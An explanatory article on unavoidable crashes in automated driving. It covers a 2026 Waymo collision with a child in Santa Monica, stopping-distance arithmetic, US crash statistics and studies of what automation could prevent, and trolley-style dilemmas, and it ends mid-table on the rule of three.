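# Unavoidable crashes and rare cases in automated driving: how often they occur and what they reveal about the software's rules

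## What is an unavoidable crash, and how does it differ from a constructed edge case?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving, within set conditions, without a human driver. Waymo already carries passengers this way in several American cities. Some crashes involving these cars are unavoidable, meaning that no action available to a specified driver, from a specified moment on, could have prevented them. Philosophers became interested in such crashes because a car that can no longer avoid hitting someone may still be able to steer, so its programmers may have decided in advance whom it will hit. Engineers dispute how relevant this is to real traffic.

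Whether a crash was unavoidable depends on which driver and which moment are specified, as a crash in Santa Monica, California, shows. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school turned left and drove north along 24th Street at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round its front and quickly crossed the street through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. These details come from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The board had not determined a cause when it released the report in March.

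According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Once she stepped out, the crash may well have been unavoidable for any driver. Federal regulators are also considering the car's speed before she appeared. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) opened an investigation five days after the crash to examine whether the car had shown appropriate caution for a street near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby.

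### Stopping distance

The physics is short. A car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance *vt* during the reaction time *t*, before the brakes bite. It then slows at a constant rate *a*. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2 and the braking lasts *v*/*a* seconds, so it covers a further *v*²/2*a*. The total is

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Two hypothetical drivers brake hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s². One takes 1.5 seconds to react, within the one to two seconds that *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (Lin, 2016) allows for a typical accident. The other, a quick ADS, takes 0.3 seconds.

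| Speed | Reaction time | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 1.5 s | 20.1 m | 12.8 m | 33 m |
| 30 mph | 0.3 s | 4.0 m | 12.8 m | 17 m |
| 15 mph | 1.5 s | 10.1 m | 3.2 m | 13 m |
| 15 mph | 0.3 s | 2.0 m | 3.2 m | 5 m |

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead. At 30 mph, the ADS stops three metres short of him. The slower-reacting driver hits him at the full 30 mph, because the car covers all 20 metres before its brakes come on. At 15 mph, both stop well short of him. The collision at 30 mph is therefore unavoidable for the slower-reacting driver once the pedestrian appears, but that driver could have avoided it by easing off ten seconds earlier, which is plenty of time to slow from 30 to 15 mph without braking hard.

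A similar calculation is possible for the Santa Monica crash. Braking at a constant rate over a given distance reduces the *square* of the speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. That is more than 15² = 225, so a car that reacted and braked exactly as this one did, but from 15 mph, would have stopped before it reached the girl. This holds whatever the reaction time and braking rate were, provided that she came into view at the same distance and that Waymo's rounded speeds are about right. By the NTSB account, a 15-mph school zone had ended some 40 feet before the point of impact, and the limit there was 25 mph, well above the car's speed.

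Whether a crash is unavoidable also depends on which actions are considered acceptable. *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions* (Robinson, Smyth and colleagues, 2021) describes an automated car on a two-way road in an area with pedestrians, when an oncoming driver swerves into its lane. Braking will not prevent the collision, but steering onto the pavement might, at the risk of hitting a pedestrian. The head-on crash is therefore unavoidable only if steering onto the pavement is ruled out. An oncoming car swerved into a Waymo's path in Los Angeles in July 2026. According to Waymo, the car struck a pedestrian who was pushing a cart, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026).

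### How an automated driving system works

An ADS repeats these steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a best guess at what it is. Prediction software estimates where each object could go over the next few seconds. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, then compares candidate manoeuvres, typically by scoring each with a formula called a cost function. The car's controls carry out the manoeuvre with the lowest score. Some developers train a single neural network to do several of these jobs, which makes the boundaries between them less clear, but the system still has to do them all.

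Each stage can fail in its own way. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia who wrote two of the early papers on the subject, points out in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) that the software may classify a pedestrian at the kerb correctly and still misjudge whether she is about to step into the road. In Santa Monica, if the Suburban hid the girl until she emerged, as Waymo's account implies, the perception stage could not have detected her before then. A planner that slows down in case a child is behind a queue of cars outside a school could have helped, and a fast reaction can't replace that precaution.

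### Inevitable collision states

Robotics has a stricter notion than "unavoidable for this driver". Fraichard and Asama introduced the *inevitable collision state*, a state of the robot, including its position and motion, from which every path it could still follow ends in a collision. A robot designed to be cautious checks its planned movements and rejects any that would lead to such a state.

Reaction time is not part of this definition. In the earlier example, the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. The car needs 12.8 metres of braking to stop, so if braking is the only manoeuvre available, it will not enter an inevitable collision state until it has travelled about seven metres further. But a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react will hit the pedestrian, so for that driver the crash is already unavoidable, even though the car could physically still stop.

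The definition also assumes knowledge of what everyone else on the road will do, which nobody has. Goodall puts the stopping time from 100 km/h at three seconds for a passenger car and eight for a loaded tractor-trailer, and guaranteeing safety would require correct predictions of the surrounding traffic for that whole time. He gives the example of what traffic researchers call a flying pass, in which a driver rushes up to a stopped queue and slips into an empty turning lane at the last moment. Until then, it looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. A car that had to be certain of avoiding a crash would take evasive action against many harmless manoeuvres every day, which would itself be dangerous. The realistic aim is to make inevitable collision states improbable.

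A stopped car can also face an unavoidable crash. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) describes a hypothetical automated car that has perfect knowledge of its surroundings and reacts almost instantly. It is waiting at a traffic light, with vehicles on every side, when a distracted truck driver approaches from behind, and it has nowhere to go. Robotaxis regularly have milder crashes while stopped. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counts 186 crashes that Waymo had reported in Los Angeles County by early October 2026, and in 82 of them the Waymo was stopped. Those 82 were not necessarily all unavoidable, since a car can stop abruptly or in a bad place. But in many of them, it is hard to see how the Waymo could have driven better in the final second.

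### Avoiding a crash and softening it

A driver who cannot prevent a collision can often still make it less harmful, and this reduction in harm has to be measured separately from avoidance. Waymo relied on this distinction to defend its car after it hit a girl in Santa Monica. According to a company statement in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), Waymo's own peer-reviewed model showed that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. A mathematical model of a competent human driver like this is called a reference driver model. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

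If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², the human driver in the model starts braking about 2.3 metres later than the Waymo did, a delay of 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. The claim is therefore a fairly modest one about reaction time, which makes it believable, though it comes from the company under investigation. It doesn't address whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for that street at that hour. A car can reduce the severity of a crash more than a person would, even when driving more slowly would have prevented the crash.

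### Ordinary crashes, edge cases and dilemmas

Writers on automated driving often run together an ordinary unavoidable crash, an edge case and a constructed dilemma.

An ordinary unavoidable crash happens in traffic and need not be unusual. In a plausible example from Denver in August 2026, a driver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian, and the driver was cited for following too closely (Metzger, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, 2026). Another case, in Dallas the same month, was fatal. According to police, a car struck a man and the impact sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

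An edge case is a rare situation, often a combination of ordinary conditions, at or beyond the limits of what engineers designed or tested a system for. For example, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m., and when someone asked Elon Musk this autumn why they could not run later, he replied, in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Kittens, tarmac and darkness are all common, but together they can keep a camera from detecting the kitten. An edge case may lead to no crash, or to an avoidable one. In San Francisco in 2025, a cat lingered for several seconds under a stationary Waymo while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to coax the cat out. The car then pulled away and killed it, which the car could have avoided by staying where it was.

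A constructed dilemma is an invented crash in which every option harms someone and the author stipulates the outcomes. The model for it is the trolley case, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. In the version that Robinson and colleagues retell, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can switch it to another track where it will kill one. Most people would pull the switch. Most people also think that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to save five patients with his organs, although the numbers are the same. The trolley *problem*, properly speaking, is the task of explaining why judgements differ between cases that look so alike. A single trolley *case* is just one of the stories, and to count as one it has to meet three conditions:

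1. A collision is imminent and unavoidable.
2. The agent can nevertheless choose how the resulting harm falls.
3. The agent knows for certain what each choice will bring about.

Jason Millar, who was then teaching robot ethics at Carleton University, adapted the trolley problem to automated driving in *An ethical dilemma* (Robohub, 2014). You are riding in an automated car on a single-lane mountain road, about to enter a narrow tunnel, when a child runs out, trips and falls in the middle of the lane. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar was more interested in who should decide than in which choice is right. He compared the choice to an end-of-life decision in medicine, which doctors generally leave to the patient, and concluded that in many such cases designers should let the person in the car decide.

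The Santa Monica crash doesn't fit this pattern well. It may have met the first condition once the girl had stepped out. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that the car could have avoided hitting her by hitting somebody else, and its software could only estimate what braking would achieve.

Engineers also invent situations when they construct edge cases in simulators and on test tracks. They set up the scene and watch what the software does, without fixing the outcome in advance. In a dilemma, the outcomes are already fixed, and the question is which is preferable. An edge case can therefore show that a car fails to see a child, which a dilemma cannot do because the car is assumed to see everything.

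### How the question reached automated driving

When Goodall took up the question, he knew of no published research on how a highly automated car should crash. He argued that automated cars would almost certainly crash, that some of the decisions leading up to a crash would have a moral side, and that there was no obvious way to put human morality into software. He assumed near-perfect vehicles to head off the objection that better sensors would make the question irrelevant. He saw the timing of the decision as the difference between these cars and human drivers. A person chooses in the moment and under stress, whereas an automated car follows logic that may have been written months or years earlier.

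His main example, adapted from the writer Gary Marcus, is a bus that veers across a two-lane bridge into the path of an automated car. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only the car. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash that involves both vehicles. Or it can try to squeeze past, which works if the bus corrects its course but otherwise causes the worst collision between the two vehicles. The car has only estimates of these outcomes and of how reliable its sensors are.

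Lin gave the discussion its vocabulary and some of its starkest examples. He argued that avoiding crashes is not enough, because an animal or a pedestrian can always dart out, so automated cars will also need "crash-optimization", meaning they must choose the course likely to do the least harm. The Waymo in Santa Monica did a mild form of this when it braked. In Lin's opening example, which is far more extreme, a car must swerve into either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old grandmother, and will kill both if it goes straight. He granted that such a case might never occur, but defended it as a kind of controlled experiment that isolates one moral consideration by holding everything else fixed. Goodall's bridge example is much closer to real driving, because the car has to compare a likely disaster with an unlikely escape, and its estimates of both may be wrong.

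## How many crashes in real traffic could no driver have avoided?

No agency counts unavoidable crashes, so an estimate has to start from the count of all crashes. US police reported about 6.18 million crashes in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Vehicles traveled 3.294 trillion miles in the US that year, so there was about one reported crash for every 533,000 miles driven.

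| Crashes in 2024 | Number | Miles of traffic per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 4,467,244 | 737,000 |
| Injury, not fatal | 1,676,700 | 2.0 million |
| Fatal | 36,297 | 91 million |
| All police-reported | 6,180,241 | 533,000 |

The fatal crashes killed 39,254 people, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles. The rate has fallen since. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts it at 1.10 for 2025, and NHTSA projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026.

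Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a single driver crashes more often than the table suggests. Police-reported crashes in 2024 involved about 10.9 million drivers, according to a summary by the National Safety Council (NSC). Drivers therefore averaged about one crash per 300,000 miles. A comparison between an automated fleet and human drivers has to use this figure, because a fleet's crash rate is its own cars' crashes divided by their miles.

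Many minor crashes are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimated that about 30% of crashes go unreported, based on weighted answers from a telephone survey completed in 2010 that covered 2,299 crashes. NSC's estimate for 2024, which includes unreported crashes, is 13.1 million, more than twice the police count. This difference matters for automated cars because their operators in California must report scrapes that two human drivers might settle between themselves.

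### The 94% figure

Goodall noted that advocates of automation often cite statistics that blame human error for most crashes. The usual figure, 94%, comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which NHTSA ran from July 2005 to December 2007. Investigators went to the scene of 5,470 crashes in which at least one light passenger vehicle had to be towed away. This weighted sample represents about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. According to NHTSA, investigators collected at least 600 items of data on each crash.

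For each crash, the investigators identified the event that led to the first impact, then normally assigned a single immediate reason for that event, which they called the critical reason. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) reports that they assigned it to drivers in 94% of crashes, vehicles in 2% and the environment in 2%, and that it was unknown in 2%. The paper describes the critical reason as often "the last failure in the causal chain", and warns readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

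Suppose a driver turning left across traffic on a wet evening misjudges the gap. The oncoming driver is ten miles an hour over the limit, his tyres are worn, and a hedge hides the junction until late. An investigator would probably record the misjudged gap as the critical reason. But a slower approach, better tyres or a trimmed hedge might each have prevented the crash too, and none of them is counted in the 94%. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reports that a 1979 investigation of 2,000 crashes traced half of them to more than one factor.

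An ADS in place of the turning driver would prevent this crash only if it judged the gap better than he did. If the ADS were driving the oncoming car instead, the turning driver would still pull out in front of it. The survey's crashes involved an estimated 3,945,000 drivers, and the investigators assigned a critical reason to 2,046,000 of them. For the other 1.9 million, nearly half, the last failure before the crash was by someone or something else, usually another driver. Some of these 1.9 million could still have braked or swerved in time, but an ADS in their place would have had to respond to somebody else's mistake.

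Of the drivers assigned the critical reason for a crash, 41% had failed to recognise a hazard because they were distracted or didn't look properly. Another 33% had made a bad decision, such as driving too fast for the conditions or misjudging a gap. An automated car doesn't get distracted, but it could still drive too fast for the conditions if its developers programmed it to.

The remaining 6% doesn't measure unavoidable crashes either. Tyres and brakes accounted for more than half of the vehicle failures, and some owners could have replaced the worn parts. Slick roads made up half of the environmental reasons, and some of those drivers could have slowed down. A driver hit from behind while waiting at a red light may have no way to avoid the crash, but it still counts towards the 94% because the driver behind her failed to stop.

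### What better sensing would prevent

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-backed research body, used the same survey to test the idea that automation would eliminate most crashes. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) asked how many crashes would remain if automated cars saw better than people and never became incapacitated, but otherwise made the same mistakes. The team reviewed the files of more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the driver-related factors into five categories, according to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020).

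| Category | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, blocked view, recognising a hazard too late | 23% (with no other category involved) |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, medical problems, sleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | Wrong or inadequate evasive manoeuvre, overcorrection | 23% |
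| Predicting | Misjudging a gap, another vehicle's speed or what someone will do | 17% |

Mueller and colleagues then imagined a future in which every vehicle drives itself, has perfect sensors and never malfunctions. They assumed these vehicles would prevent the crashes in the first two rows, which make up 33% of the total, but the other 67% could remain.

The 23% for sensing is low compared with the original survey, in which recognition errors were the critical reason in about 39% of all crashes (41% of those assigned to drivers). The two categories don't match exactly, but much of the gap probably comes from crashes in which someone noticed a hazard too late and also made another error, such as speeding. Better sensors might have prevented some of those crashes, so 33% is a cautious estimate even under the study's own assumptions.

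The 67% consists largely of crashes that people could have avoided by driving differently, so it is not a lower limit on what automation can achieve. IIHS said that automated cars could avoid these crashes too if developers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. The cars would have to obey traffic laws and sometimes drive more slowly than a person would, for example where there are many pedestrians. The researchers judged some crashes unavoidable, such as those caused by a blowout or a broken axle.

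IIHS illustrated its point with the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. The automated system at first had trouble identifying her. Once it did, it failed to predict that she would cross in front of it and then failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre. An automated system can therefore make prediction and execution errors much like those in the table.

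Developers objected to the assumption that their cars would take the same risks as people. PAVE (2020), a coalition that includes companies developing automated cars, pointed out that software can be written never to speed or break traffic laws, behaviour the study linked to 38% of crashes. PAVE added this 38% to the 34% already credited to automation, for a total of 72%. It used 34% because early coverage, including AASHTO Journal's *Study*, gave 24% for sensing, while the published paper gives 23%. In Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), PAVE also said that no developer had hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed.

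PAVE is right that a company can choose to build a law-abiding car. Its 72% figure is less certain, because PAVE assumes that removing the speeding or illegal manoeuvre would have prevented every crash that involved one. The shares in the table add up to 114%, so many crashes fall into more than one category. A driver who was speeding may also have misjudged a gap, and might still have crashed at the legal limit, though more slowly. PAVE also said the study was about road deaths, but the study sampled crashes of all severities above a threshold.

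The coalition itself called any such estimate "fundamentally speculative", according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, another industry group, replied that cutting deaths by even a third would be something to be proud of. In a later IIHS study of real driving, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026). That reduction is much closer to PAVE's figure than to a third, even though these cars share the road with human drivers.

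### Crashes that a perfect car cannot escape

An automated car with no faults of its own would still crash sometimes. Goodall set aside failures of hardware, software, perception and reasoning, which a better system could in principle avoid, and asked which crashes would remain. As long as people drive, their mistakes will cause some of them. He cited an estimate that, even if every new vehicle sold in the United States were fully automated, replacing 90% of the fleet would take 30 years.

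In his example, a car is boxed in at a traffic light as a truck approaches from behind. The stopped car's task is easier if the vehicle behind is an ordinary car doing 30 mph and there is a little free space ahead. Even then, the approaching driver needs 12.8 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s². Until he is that close, he can still brake in time, and the stopped car can't be sure that he won't. After that, the stopped car has less than a second before impact.

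If the stopped car reacts instantly and accelerates at a brisk 3 m/s², it moves less than two metres before the other car hits it from behind. By then it is doing about 7 mph, so the relative speed at impact is roughly 23 mph instead of 30. If another car's bumper is a metre ahead, even this small improvement is impossible. Moving off earlier would gain more time, but the car would then also pull away from many drivers who were about to brake normally.

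Without human drivers, cars would still share the road with animals, pedestrians and cyclists. Goodall reports that in 2000 the US had 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists. These add up to 380,000, equal to about 6% of the police-reported total for 2024. He claims only that even a perfect car could not avoid some of these crashes. It could surely avoid many of them, since a large share of pedestrians and cyclists are visible well before they are in danger.

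In many animal crashes, whether the driver could have avoided the collision depends on speed. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² with no delay needs 51 metres to stop from 60 mph on a dry road. If a deer jumps out 40 metres ahead and oncoming traffic rules out a swerve, the car hits it at about 28 mph. From 52 mph, the same car would stop just in time. At 60 mph, no driver could avoid the crash once the deer is in the road, however good the sensors are.

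A car with perfect hardware and software could avoid more of these crashes by slowing down wherever an animal might be hiding, which on a wooded road could mean the whole way. At some point, passengers and the drivers behind would find this intolerable, so the number of unavoidable crashes depends partly on how much delay people will accept.

### What the crash reports of automated cars contain

Crash reports from California show how often automated cars are hit while stopped. Since 2014, the state has required companies testing automated cars to report collisions. They now have ten days to report any crash on a public road that causes injury, death or property damage. In *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the 970 reports available in April 2026, dated October 2014 to March 2026. They used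 a large language model to extract details from each report, then sorted the crashes by fixed rules.

| Type of crash | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crash with the automated car stopped | 266 | 27.4% |
| Other or ambiguous | 212 | 21.9% |
| Conflict from the side at an intersection | 180 | 18.6% |
| Lane change or merge | 156 | 16.1% |
| Kerbside or parked vehicle | 116 | 12.0% |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 17 | 1.8% |
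| Turn across another vehicle's path | 14 | 1.4% |
| Low-speed stop or obstruction | 9 | 0.9% |

Alam and colleagues grouped all the crashes in which the automated car was stopped, not only the rear-end ones. The groups add up to 472 reports, or 49% of the total. They include 108 cars stopped at intersections and 67 stopped in traffic. Another 23 had stopped because of an obstruction or uncertainty, and in those cases it is fair to ask whether the car should have stopped.

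Older records give a similar proportion. Song and colleagues studied 168 crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. The car was stopped in 41% of them and slowing down in another 10%. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The cars had test drivers, and the automated system disengaged during the sequence in 24% of the crashes. A collision was the next event in 68% of those cases, so it is hard to say whether the person or the software was responsible for the final moments before impact.

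*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 322 two-party crashes involving vehicles in autonomous mode between April 2018 and January 2024. Damage was slight in 75.5% of them and severe in 2.8%. Just over half happened on the approach to an intersection, where cars slow down, queue and set off again.

A car that is stopped when it is hit may still share the blame. Alam and colleagues suggest that an automated car may brake legally but at a time or to a degree that the driver behind does not expect. Li and colleagues likewise found that people's expectations of how others would behave contributed to the more serious intersection crashes, as did habitual traffic violations. If an automated car stops at a yellow light that most drivers would have gone through, the driver behind may hit it. That driver should have left more room,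 but smoother braking by the automated car might also have prevented the crash.

Alam and colleagues found that the other road user was blamed in 82.9% of the reports and the automated car in 14.0%. The manufacturer fills in each report, although its representative certifies it under penalty of perjury, and the language model classified responsibility from the manufacturer's account. The researchers caution that reported blame does not establish what caused a crash. Some of the 970 reports also describe cars that were not driving themselves. Song and colleagues excluded 65 of the first 233 reports in the same archive for that reason.

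The reports also lack much of the information needed to reconstruct a crash. The automated car's speed before the crash was unavailable in 76% of them, and the other party's speed in 88%. Both vehicles' lanes were missing about as often. In 71% of the reports, details of the vehicles' movements were inconsistent, which Alam and colleagues attribute to conflicts within the forms, limits of their own extraction software and real ambiguity. The reports can therefore reasonably be used for a rough picture of a crash, such as a stopped car and a rear impact, but not to work out whether anyone had time to react.

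### The range the evidence allows

The answer depends on whether "no driver" means nobody involved in the crash or only the driver of one particular car.

If "no driver" means nobody involved in the crash, the share is probably a few per cent. The causation survey's investigators attributed 4% of crashes to vehicles or the environment, and somebody could have prevented some of those with new tyres or a lower speed. Adding every collision with an animal, a pedestrian or a cyclist would bring the total to around 10%, which is far too high. The survey also covered only crashes serious enough for a tow truck, so applying its percentages to all crashes gives only a rough estimate. Even 2% of the police-reported crashes in 2024 would be about 124,000.

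The share of crashes that one particular car could not have avoided is much higher, perhaps between a quarter and a half. The lower figure comes from the California reports in which a stopped automated car was rear-ended, and the upper one from all the reports in which it was stopped. Some of those cars had stopped badly, which would lower the estimate, but some moving cars could not have avoided their crashes either, which would raise it. The 82.9% of crashes in which the other party was blamed is too high to use, because a driver with the right of way can often still brake. If a quarter of a human driver's police-reported crashes were unavoidable for that driver, the driver would have an unavoidable one about every 1.2 million miles.

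A high share of unavoidable crashes can be a sign of good driving. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance and could not have avoided 25 of them. An ADS with 68% fewer crashes would have 32 over the same distance. If it still had all 25 unavoidable ones, they would make up 78% of its crashes, even though it was no more likely than a person to have one. Unavoidable crashes per mile are a better basis for comparing drivers, but counting them requires someone to identify each one.

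None of these databases has a field for "unavoidable", and adding one would not be simple. A police officer or an investigator can observe a dent, a wet road or a car's position, but would have to judge whether the crash was unavoidable, and the answer depends on which driver, moment and manoeuvres they have in mind. Two careful investigators could tick different boxes for the same crash, and a manufacturer would have an interest in ticking "yes".

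Alam and colleagues recommend that the forms include more detail on lane position, relative motion, intersection layout and the other road user's behaviour. If the forms also recorded speeds and sightlines, an analyst could calculate whether a given driver would have stopped in time. But someone would still have to decide what reaction time to assume and how fast the driver should have been going.

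## How often does a crash offer a choice of whom to hit?

A driver who can't avoid a crash, like the one hit from behind at a red light, usually has no influence over who gets hurt either. A *victim choice* is a real crash situation in which the driver can still control which person the crash harms. Five things must be true at once:

1. Some collision is certain, whatever the driver does.
2. At least two manoeuvres remain open.
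3. Those manoeuvres harm different people.
4. The driver can tell all this in time to act on it.
5. The car will still do what the driver asks of it.

The chance that all five conditions hold is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second among crashes that meet the first, and so on. Only the first has even a rough estimate, so the calculation below uses invented figures for the other four, purely to show how the multiplication works. It starts with the 10.9 million drivers in police-reported US crashes in 2024 and assumes that a quarter of them could not have avoided the crash.

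| Condition | Assumed share | Drivers left |
|---|---|---|
| Collision certain | 25% | 2,725,000 |
| Two manoeuvres open | 10% | 272,500 |
| Different people harmed | 5% | 13,625 |
| Driver can tell in time | 5% | 681 |
| Car still obeys | 50% | 341 |

That leaves about 340 drivers a year, or one for every 9.7 billion miles of traffic. This result is very sensitive to the guessed shares. Doubling every share would raise it to about 11,000 drivers a year, and halving every share would lower it to about 11.

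An automated car would differ most from a human driver on the fourth condition. If it recognised the situation half the time instead of one time in twenty, the total would rise tenfold, to 3,400. But the World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) predicts the opposite, because better perception and faster reactions would also let the car avoid the collision or soften it. With 68% fewer crashes, the reduction IIHS found for Waymo, the 3,400 would fall to about 1,100, still three times the human figure. The inputs are too weak to settle the matter, but better sensors wouldn't necessarily make choices of whom to hit rarer.

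### Stopping or swerving

The conditions for such a choice also conflict. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car moving slowly enough for its driver to make a meaningful decision is unlikely to be in a dilemma, while one moving fast enough to be in a dilemma probably can't be controlled well enough to choose who gets hurt.

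Some arithmetic supports the first half of this. Tyres have limited grip, and braking and steering both use it. Suppose a car can accelerate at up to 7 m/s² in any direction, as in the earlier examples, and must move two metres sideways to miss a person standing in the road. If it uses all its grip for steering, moving that far takes √(2 × 2/7), or about 0.76 seconds.

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways | Stretch where it can swerve but not stop |
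|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3.2 m | 5.1 m | none |
| 30 mph | 12.8 m | 10.1 m | 2.7 m (0.2 s) |
| 45 mph | 28.9 m | 15.2 m | 13.7 m (0.7 s) |
| 60 mph | 51.4 m | 20.3 m | 31.1 m (1.2 s) |

Below about 24 mph, a car that has room to swerve round someone also has room to stop. At 30 mph, the car can avoid a person by swerving but not by stopping only if they appear within a stretch of road less than three metres long. A slower reaction moves this stretch further from the car without changing its length. Real cars take time to start turning and have to straighten up afterwards, which makes the stretch shorter.

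At 60 mph, the stretch is long enough to matter, so the second half of Himmelreich's argument is weaker. A swerve at the limit of grip may end in a spin, but not always. Choices of whom to hit that involve a pedestrian should therefore occur mostly on fast roads, which usually have fewer pedestrians. An oncoming truck is different, because it keeps coming even if the car stops. This is one reason Goodall's example of the bus on the bridge is more plausible than an example with a child in a city street.

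### The objection that it will not happen

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues called arguments from cases where a car must choose whom to hit "too contrived to be of practical use" and said that they should not inform engineering or policy. They argued that such cases are unlikely on real roads, difficult to detect and too hard to respond to reliably. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field's unsolved problems, lists the same three objections.

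Anthony and De Freitas (2019) wrote in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* that there is no evidence of human drivers ever having to decide instantly between two fatal outcomes with no alternative. The psychologist David Ludden, summarising the team's point about detection in *How Safe Are Driverless Cars?*, explains that a driver's foot is on the brake before she is consciously aware of, say, a girl on a bicycle and a man on the shoulder, so she can't weigh one against the other.

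Anthony and De Freitas added that an automated car is unlikely to detect personal details, let alone someone's profession. They were criticizing the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people around the world whom an automated car should spare, with characters such as executives, female doctors and babies in strollers. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, the experiment's creators acknowledged that its scenarios assumed complete certainty about who was in the road and who would die.

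This is a strong objection to ranking doctors above executives, but a weaker one against choices between victims in general. A car can face such a choice without knowing who the people are. It only needs to detect, for example, one person to the left and three to the right, and its sensors are designed to do that.

Engineers have mostly agreed with De Freitas. Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, said that the team had never had to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother", according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'*. Such a choice, he said, would usually mean that someone had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier. He said the answer was almost always to brake hard, because the system has more certain information about what is directly ahead than about what is to the side, and it controls a straight stop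 more precisely than a swerve.

Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that these questions never come up for human drivers and won't come up for self-driving cars. According to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet*, a 2021 review of manufacturers' reports found no mention of trolley problems, although General Motors, Nvidia and AutoX did discuss ethically complex situations as edge cases.

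Chatham's advice to brake is sound for most emergencies. His remark about a mistake seconds earlier applies less widely, because another driver may have made the mistake, and Google's engineers can't fix that.

### What miles without a case can prove

Statisticians can use the rule of three to judge a claim like "we have never met one". If cases occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is *e*^(−*rN*). This chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. A fleet's record of *N* miles without a case therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3/*N*.

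The table applies the rule to several illustrative distances, then scales the highest rate not ruled out to the 3.294 trillion miles Americans drove in 2024.

| Miles without a case | Highest rate not ruled out | US cases per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 per million miles | 3.3 million |
| 100 million | 1 per 33 million miles | 99,000 |
| 200 million | 1 per 67 million miles | 49,000 |
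| 1 billion | 1 per 333 million miles | 9,900 |
| 36 billion | 1 per 12 billion miles | 275 |

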